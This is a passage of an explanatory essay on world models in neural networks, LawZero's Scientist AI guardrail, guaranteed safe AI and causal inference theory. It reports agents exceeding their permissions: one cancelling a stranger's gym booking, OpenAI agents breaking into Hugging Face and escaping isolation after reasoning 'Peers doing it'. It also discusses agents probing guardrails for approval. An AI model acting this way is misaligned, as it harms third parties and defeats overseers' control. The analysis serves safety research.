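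A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations partway through a computation until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black, and then let the network finish. If the network was using the board, it should now predict the legal moves on the edited board. Its predictions differed from those moves by an average of 2.68 moves without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

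The original probes had to be nonlinear, so it was unclear how much of the board state they were computing themselves rather than reading from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later research found that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The update takes a board and a move and gives the next board, so it is a world model even in the strict sense.

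Othello is an unusually favourable case, with two advantages that the hospital records lacked. The moves fully determine the board, so there is no hidden cause, and random play includes moves that no sensible player would make.

### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. They generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

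All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move over 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. A better test uses sequences of several moves. If two routes bring the taxi to the same intersection, and its destination is the same, then it is in the same state and the network should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers called this compression. They also tested distinction, which is whether a network recognises continuations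 that are legal from one state but not from another.

Finally, they added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones that always left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression score (0 to 1) | Distinction score (recall, 0 to 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
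| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The team also tried to reconstruct a street map from the networks' routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Scattered mistakes did not seem to explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

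Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from the new position. When they inserted an intersection and fed in a move, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets and was among the five most active for 93%.

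The network's trouble was keeping track of where it was. It stores more than 4,000 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. Training rides started about 9 moves from their destination, but in the test that produced the strange map the typical distance was 32. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a harsh version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

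This corrects the earlier diagnosis for one network, but not for the two trained on shortest routes, where the same probes worked reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections. Even the first network's directions would still be unreliable, because it has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position.

Training data made the largest difference. Shortest routes contain almost no wrong turns, so a detour takes the network outside its training envelope, the range of situations and actions that its data cover. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, so the variety of moves may not fully explain the difference.

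The training objective matters too. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one of which also learned to predict its next internal state, as Teoh and colleagues propose. A probe trained to identify the intersection reached after each move was right 95% of the time for the network with the added objective and 82% for the other. This somewhat supports Dubois's view that researchers can get better world models by adjusting next-token training.

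### Orbits without Newton

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also explains much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, with the coordinates written as tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation.

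The researchers then tested how the network applied what it had learned. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the forces. The researchers trained the network a little further on small sets of examples in which the answer was always a simple function of the state, then examined its answers for other cases. If the network represented orbits in Newton's terms, it should give similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

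It also did badly when asked for the force itself. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. In a larger experiment, a program searched for a formula that would reproduce the network's force predictions. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the program came back with F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and it found a different formula for each of the five samples. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have inferred it from the positions. The researchers allowed for this by giving it two known force values for each test orbit. A comparison method that received the true state did recover Newton's law.

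*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. These tokens start training unrelated, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only partly, and in its internal representation a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clumps.

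Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. When the network could use the last 100 positions, its activations still did not encode Newton's forces clearly (R² of about 0.9), though they encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). When it could use only the last two, they encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to predict the next one using Newton's laws, because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

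So the network with the longer memory had learned Kepler's model. Liu and colleagues found that for undisturbed orbits, it made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The difference would matter if somebody changed the orbit, for example by firing a spacecraft's engine. Newton's method can continue from the new position and velocity, while a curve fitted to the last 100 points still reflects the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that capture the mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar cases like this. None of the training orbits contained an engine burn, so training did not reward learning Newton's method over Kepler's.

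### Do the results apply to large models?

Unlike a chatbot, each of these networks learned from a single kind of sequence, in a small world whose true state the researchers knew exactly. Their successes show that next-token training can produce an accurate internal state without explicitly training for it, and that the network can use that state to make its predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found Othello boards in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, but only after training them on Othello moves. This does not show that such models would learn a board from ordinary text. Dubois cites work that comes closer, in which researchers found the locations of places and the dates of events encoded in Llama-2, but encoding such facts is not the same as predicting what an action will do.

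The failures are even harder to generalize to large language models. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a large language model is trained on many physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law and a program that applies it. It may still fail to use the law when a problem does not look like physics, but the orbit experiment does not measure how often.

The warning that a high score on a task can hide inconsistencies does apply to large models. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on compression. Today's leading models are several generations newer and reason far better, but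 that alone doesn't show that they are more consistent, since GPT-4's puzzle score was already perfect. A low compression score also doesn't prove that a model tracked the state incorrectly, because Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network failed the compression test even in cases where it had placed both routes at the right intersection.

### Training on the results of actions

Next-token prediction is also only part of how developers now train language models. As If Anyone Builds It points out, GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned only to match their training text, while later models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and receives a reward that depends on how well it did. In a simple version, training then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

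(R − b) × the gradient of log p(the tokens the model wrote)

where R is the reward for the attempt and b is the average reward. Next-token training uses the same gradient, but with text that people wrote and a constant weight in place of R − b. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself. Attempts that went better than average become more likely and the others less likely, whether or not a person would have written anything similar. This removes the limit in Yu's proof, because the model no longer has to copy anyone.

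It also changes what kind of data the model learns from. When a model chooses an action during training, the choice depends only on the text in front of it and on chance, so once that text is known, there is no hidden confounder like severity in the hospital ward. The model can still learn only about actions it tries, but it learns about those from interventions, not only from the associations to which Pearl thought deep learning was limited.

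*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Such an agent can run code instead of predicting its output. It can also write down what each option would probably lead to before choosing one, which amounts to a rollout in words.

None of this guarantees a good world model. A reward for fixing a bug does not depend on whether the model could have predicted which tests would fail, and an agent that can easily try again may succeed without predicting them. Theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model, but they depend on how "capable" is defined. Developers can also train for prediction directly. Zhu describes systems that learn to predict the next observation from records of an agent's actions, either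 in a separate simulator or within the agent's own network.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels", because people, described at a comparable level, are predictors of their next sense data. The post is right that "next-token predictor" now describes the form of a model's output better than the whole of its training, but the analogy doesn't establish that language models and brains learn equally good models of the world. How well a model predicts the effects of an action has to be measured, for example with the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

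## The case for a predictor kept apart from the agent

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its actions, but it also trains the model to bring about whatever results earn a reward. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks this is dangerous. He wants a separate predictor that judges proposed actions and has no goals of its own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build one.

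Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an accident involving an AI agent. An Australian user asked the agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The software around the agent could have blocked the agent's request if it had first used a separate predictor to check whether the request would cancel somebody else's booking.

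An agent could predict the consequences of its own actions, but it may foresee harm and go ahead anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Beforehand, one agent wrote in its reasoning that such an attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

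### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's design, Scientist AI, starting with the training data. People write to persuade, to please or to get something, and a model that learns to imitate their text may also learn to imitate their aims. So before training, a step called contextualisation rewrites every record as a true statement. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "The product is safe" becomes "Company X stated in March that its product is safe". Whether the product is safe becomes a latent variable, an unobserved fact whose probability the system has to estimate.

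Suppose that 80% of similar products are safe, and that companies call a product safe 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the company's statement raises the probability that the product is safe from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

If a thousand websites then copy the press release, the figure should hardly change, because the company's statement already explains the copies. Ordinary next-token training on those thousand pages would make a model more likely to write that the product is safe. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people making the claims and little about the Earth.

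Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The line between the two kinds of record is also not always clear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, although this is neither a measurement nor a theorem. Under the paper's stricter rule, it would be a hypothesis with very strong support. Because the system treats recorded facts as certain, it cannot easily recover from a false one.

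### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x, D)

where D is the contextualised data. To calculate this exactly, one would take every structural causal model that a computer program can express, with shorter programs starting out more probable. One would then reweight each model by how well it explains the data, and average their answers about y. No computer can do that, so a neural network approximates the result. Because the posterior ranges over causal models, the Predictor can also take questions about interventions, with do(x) in the context.

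Most of the records show only that somebody claimed something, so the Predictor needs a way to learn from them what is true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record is that an author claimed x, the proposals must include x itself. The Predictor assigns each proposal a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities so that the proposals together explain the records better. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to receive higher probabilities than competing explanations because a single fact, such as a compound being toxic, can explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in many languages.

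They present this as an assumption that needs testing. The network could instead treat "x is true" as meaning "most people would say x", which would also explain many records. They argue that this reading would fit the measurements and the contradictions between sources less well. Their argument is plausible where measurements are plentiful, but less so for questions where nearly all the evidence is what people say.

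The Explainer also helps with hard questions after training. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor judges the steps and uses them to give a more confident answer than it could without the sketch. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a proof system in which an untrusted prover makes suggestions and a trustworthy verifier checks them. The Explainer's suggestions can therefore be inventive, or even misleading, as long as the Predictor is neutral.

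### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A predictor can improve its accuracy by changing the world to fit its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose its World Cup match and then plays badly for Brazil to make sure it does. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training. The developers fix the data in advance, and the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network may not depend on the effects its predictions would have when used. The training has no equivalent of the reward R in reinforcement learning. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but it isn't rewarded for causing them.

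This rule is strict for an organisation with customers. If LawZero dropped a version of the Predictor because its forecasts had led to bad outcomes for clients, it would be selecting versions by their consequences, which the paper forbids. The developers may add those outcomes to the data for a later version, but only as further observations to be explained.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need special treatment. For example, a bank might have a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, and a 90% chance if the forecast is high enough to start a run on its deposits. Both 2% and 90% would be accurate forecasts, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. In Scientist AI, the Predictor estimates how likely the bank would be to fail after each forecast the system might publish. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would be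 accurate if published, using written criteria such as which would do less harm. Making sure that these hypothetical estimates are accurate is an open problem, according to Fornasiere and colleagues.

The paper also states consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping their labels must leave the training process unchanged. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecasts affect the direction. A Predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it can steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many hidden preferences but not all, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to test from the outside.

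### A software patch as an example

A program separate from the Predictor, called the scaffold, proposes actions, perhaps by calling on an ordinary AI agent. In Lu and Bengio's example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. Here is how the system might handle this proposal, with invented numbers.

The scaffold first gathers evidence. The results of automated tests count as facts, while the vendor's assurance that the patch is harmless and a forum user's report that it caused a crash count as claims. The Explainer generates the hypothesis that the risk depends on whether the company's servers run an outdated library. The Predictor estimates a 20% chance that they do. It also estimates a 30% chance that the patch will cause an outage if the library is outdated, and 1% if it isn't. The chance of an outage if the company installs the patch is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%,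 compared with 2% if it waits.

The guardrail compares the two options and blocks the patch if

log-odds(harm | do(install)) − log-odds(harm | do(wait)) ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people choose. The difference here is 1.27, which means that installing the patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about 3.6. If the threshold is a doubling of the odds (α = 0.69), the guardrail blocks the patch. The scaffold can then check the servers. If the library turns out to be up to date, the risk with the patch falls to 1%, below the risk of waiting, and the guardrail lets it through. It would run the same comparison for other harms, such as a new security hole, and in doubtful cases it could refer the decision to a person.

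The rule applies to answers as well as actions. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would. It also assigns a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

Because this threshold measures risk in log-odds, it would block an action that raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which doubles the odds. It would allow one that raises the chance from 40% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the absolute increase is far larger. The rule also treats waiting as the safe choice. That may be wrong for a security patch, because waiting leaves a known weakness open. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

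### The safety theorem

Everything so far depends on a Predictor that is only an approximation. It might underestimate harm in just those cases where doing so would serve some hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem says that at every point in training

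p(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

At each level of loss, some share of the randomly initialised networks with about that loss is dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share at any level.

The proof is short. If at most C × R of the networks are dangerous at each level of loss, the same holds for all levels together. The important question is whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For a chatbot to gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, for example, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. C should be small because no training signal favours the dangerous networks.

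Bengio and colleagues offer that number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. In a real network they would be related. A Predictor that underrates slow psychological harm in general could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and such a Predictor might not be rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors coincide with the ways in which Predictors commonly vary. Their main protection is to require that training include enough questions about harm for such an error to raise the loss. But nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove it.

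A more basic limit is that the theorem measures danger by the posterior, which is what the data and the prior make probable, rather than by what is true. An honest Predictor trained on everything known in 1930 would probably have approved the refrigerant Freon, because nobody yet suspected it would damage the ozone layer. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from their argument, along with deliberate misuse. In the hospital example from the first section, a good Bayesian system without the severity column should at least give some probability to a hidden cause, but how much would depend on its prior.

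The guardrail might be inadequate even with a perfect posterior. A hundred actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would all pass the test above, but if their effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 148. The authors say designers must check this for each use. LawZero describes the result in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

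### Objections to Scientist AI

The guardrail needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They argue that theirs doesn't need to, because no training process optimises the Predictor against it. The designers can also write the definition in ordinary language, and the Predictor can consider several interpretations of it and err on the side of caution.

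This reply works for the Predictor but not for the agent it supervises. When the guardrail blocks a plan, the agent revises it and tries again, so it is in effect searching for plans that the guardrail accepts. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans and the agent submits 100 harmful variants, each with an independent chance of being accepted, the probability that at least one is accepted is 63%. The agent doesn't need to intend deception for this to happen, and neither did the controller in the Doom experiment.

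The comparison with proof systems is weakest here because a good verifier is hard to fool whatever the prover submits, while the accuracy that Bengio and colleagues argue for is an average over the questions the Predictor is likely to meet. They say the Predictor may be confidently wrong on rare questions. A strong agent under pressure to get its plans approved may find such questions far more often than ordinary users would. Limiting the number of attempts and treating repeated rejections as a warning sign would help.

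Another objection is that a predictor without goals can still serve an agent that has them. Anyone could put the Predictor in a planning loop and ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. If someone asks what would cure cancer soonest, the most accurate answer might be to build an autonomous agent. The authors agree that their guarantees do not prevent such uses, and that a system containing the Predictor may be an agent. They answer that the system's goals would be written in code that people can inspect, and that the guardrail would check each action. LawZero is itself working on such agents.

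Keeping the predictor apart from the agent is an improvement if the people running the system are careful and well-meaning. It removes goals that nobody chose, but people can still choose bad ones. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict access, for example by refusing questions about what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. The guardrail must still predict what people and other AI systems will do, so the system needs that ability even if the public can't use it.

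The Predictor may also have knowledge or goals that never appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Explainer will expose these, because the statements it proposes must improve the predictions. A network with a hidden goal would have to reveal it in those statements or make coordinated errors, which would raise its loss. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words.

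Finally, a system that cannot experiment may learn more slowly than one that can, and companies would then have little reason to use it. The paper argues that a good Predictor could in principle do anything a next-token model can, because contextualised data keep all the information in the original text, but no experiment has tested this.

### Evidence from guardrails that exist

None of the works on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reported a trained Predictor. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up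 to C$300 million, so it should soon have far more money.

The closest available evidence comes from guardrails that use an ordinary language model as the predictor. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models as agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the main experiments, the same model served as both agent and predictor. In one version, consulting the predictor was optional for the agent. In another, closer to LawZero's plan, the guardrail checked actions before the agent carried them out and could block them. The table compares agents without predictions to agents under this compulsory guardrail.

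| Model | Office work: safety score (0–100) | Office work: task completion (0–100) | Household tasks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer at office work, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. In household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The guardrail also required about six times as many tokens per office task and three times as many per household task. Optional advice from the predictor was less effective. It lowered the office safety score for two of the models, and agents that consulted the predictor often changed their action without making it safer.

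The researchers then altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent for office tasks. When they replaced the content with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7. An agent can break fewer rules because it gets less done, so a guardrail's safety score means little without the completion score.

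They also replaced the predictions with the actual result of running each action in a copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own predictions, so better forecasts of the next step would probably not have helped this agent much. Some violations came later, after actions that had passed the check. Looking further ahead might catch more of them, but in a separate test on recorded runs, several of the models identified far fewer risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step.

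The predictors in these experiments were four language models with ordinary training, not Scientist AI, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. But a LawZero guardrail would also have difficulty predicting several steps ahead and getting an agent to respond sensibly to a refusal. Lu and Bengio describe the guardrail as one layer of protection, to be used with restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot influence.

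### Guaranteed safe AI

A Scientist AI guardrail relies on probabilities from a neural network. A stricter proposal asks for a proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio among them, called it guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model written in mathematics, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that

p(violation | policy, world model) ≤ ε

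where ε is a small number that people have agreed to accept. An untrusted AI can look for both the policy and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

A warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second. In its world model, the robot reacts within 0.1 seconds and its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. It then needs at most 0.2 metres to react and 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to brake. If it brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 0.7 metres, it will never hit anything that stands still. This holds wherever the obstacle is, including positions that no test would have covered.

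Now suppose somebody spills oil on the floor, and the brakes become half as effective. The robot needs 1.2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, although the proof contains no mistake. The main objection to the proposal is that a proof covers the model and not the world. One answer is to put the uncertainty into the model. If the proof allows for brakes a quarter as effective as normal, it covers the oil, but the robot must brake 2.2 metres away from everything and may be of little use in a narrow aisle. Another answer is to monitor the robot and switch to a simple fallback, such as moving very slowly, as soon as its movements depart from the model, which works if the departure is detected before any harm occurs.

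Harm is hard to define for Scientist AI, and harder still for the specification, because a proof needs a formula. A collision is easy to define using positions and distances, but it's much harder to write a formula for manipulating a voter or damaging someone's mental health. Scientist AI can work with a definition in plain words, but it gives only an estimate.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

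Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to put these ideas into practice. The programme aimed to combine scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme was to develop a language for world models and specifications, along with a platform for checking proofs. Another was to use machine learning to help experts build the models and to train systems that a verifier could check. A third was to apply the results in the real world.

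The second part did not go ahead as planned. In June 2025 ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), offered £18 million to a single team to lead the programme's next phase. By November ARIA had decided to stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools and to broaden the tools themselves, explaining in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents could quickly produce formally verified products. In 2026 ARIA also turned the applied part of the programme towards cybersecurity, and Dalrymple became ARIA's technical adviser on the programme.

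The programme has moved from building a gatekeeper to building tools for verification. In its 2026 update ARIA still planned to "mature the toolsuite into open, usable infrastructure", which suggests the tools were not yet ready for wide use. The change makes sense given what AI can now do. If AI agents can produce the proofs, as the revised thesis envisages, finding them is no longer the main obstacle. Writing the world model and the specification remains hard, but it is easier for software than for most things, because the rules of a programming language determine what a program will do.

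Even in software, a proof covers only what the model includes. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, apart from a service that let them install software packages. They reached it through an unknown flaw in that service. A proof that the service was their only route to the internet would have been correct but would not have stopped them.

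## Whether causal knowledge can be learned without acting

LawZero wants its Predictor to forecast what would happen if somebody installed a software patch, although the Predictor learns only from records and never installs anything. A language model trained only to continue text is in a similar position. Whether either can learn to predict the effects of actions is partly a mathematical question, and some of the relevant theorems seem to conflict.

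### Two models with the same records

Suppose a set of records lists two variables, X and Y. In half the records both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. A fair coin U could have produced them in at least two ways:

- Common cause: X = U and Y = U
- Direct effect: X = U and Y = X

| Model | Records with X = Y = 0 | Records with X = Y = 1 | Y = 1 under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
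| Direct effect | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If somebody sets X to 1 by hand, Y still follows the coin in the common-cause model, but in the direct-effect model Y follows X and is always 1. More records of the same kind will never show which model is correct. Recording the coin would not help either, because the coin, X and Y always agree in both models when nobody sets X.

The records do narrow the range of possible answers. In half the cases both X and Y were 1, so under do(X = 1) the probability that Y is 1 must be at least 50%. The two models give the lowest and highest probabilities possible. For the hospital ward in the first section, the records without the severity column show that between 29% and 79% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and between 35% and 85% if nobody were. The treatment could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 56 percentage points or raise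 it by as much as 44.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. If we draw a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that the facts at one level settle every question at the next. Between seeing and doing, this holds without exception. For every causal model, there is another that would produce the same observational records but a different result under some intervention.

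The proof for seeing and doing generalises the coin example. We can build a rival model that matches the records but in which one hidden cause sets all the variables, or, if the variables in the true model do not affect one another, a rival in which they do. In one of the paper's examples, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. The treatment may have no effect, or the quarter of patients who were untreated and did not recover may have needed it. The records would be the same in both cases, but in the second, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

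A larger network or more data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because the rival models fit all of that data equally well. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion using different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Including actions in the records does not solve the problem either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two environments produce identical logs of states, actions and rewards, but the same action has different effects in each.

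### What breaks the tie

Setting X to 1 ten times quickly separates the coin models. If Y is ever 0, the direct-effect model is wrong. If Y is 1 every time, the common-cause model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. The experiment has to change X, though, because setting X to 1 when the coin has already landed on 1 gives the same result in both models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies simple deterministic systems and measures how far an experiment must depart from the recorded conditions to distinguish between such models.

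Without an experiment, a learner needs an assumption. If it assumes that X comes before Y and that no hidden factor affects both, only the direct-effect model is left. Researchers usually write such assumptions as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They can then use a set of rules called do-calculus to determine whether the effect of an action can be calculated from the graph and the records. Pearl's adjustment formula, which gave the right answer for the ward, follows from these rules.

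Another method, called front-door adjustment, works even when a hidden factor affects both treatment and recovery. Suppose a drug works only by raising the level of some substance in the blood, and the hidden factor affects that level only through the choice of treatment. We can then estimate how the drug changes the level and how the level changes recovery, and combine the two estimates.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns learners that assume nothing about causes. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old saying in the field, "no causes-in, no causes-out". A system can gain causal knowledge without acting only if its data or built-in assumptions already contain enough causal information.

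### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from what an agent can do instead of from its data. Their agent makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret, δ, is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's expected score. Richens and Everitt consider many changes to the world, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, hiding it from the agent, or applying a random mixture of these. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

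They prove that if the agent's regret is zero under all these changes, its choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the score. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the state of the world. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may lack weak causal links.

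The coin models can illustrate how the method works. Suppose an agent has to bet on Y without seeing X or the coin. We tell it that a random device will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is then

q × θ, where θ = p(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

A good agent bets on 1 once the product qθ exceeds one half, so if it switches its bet at some value of q, we can infer that θ = 1/(2q). It switches at q = 0.5 in the direct-effect world, but never has a reason to prefer 1 in the common-cause world. We can recover the whole causal model by looking for such switching points under many mixtures.

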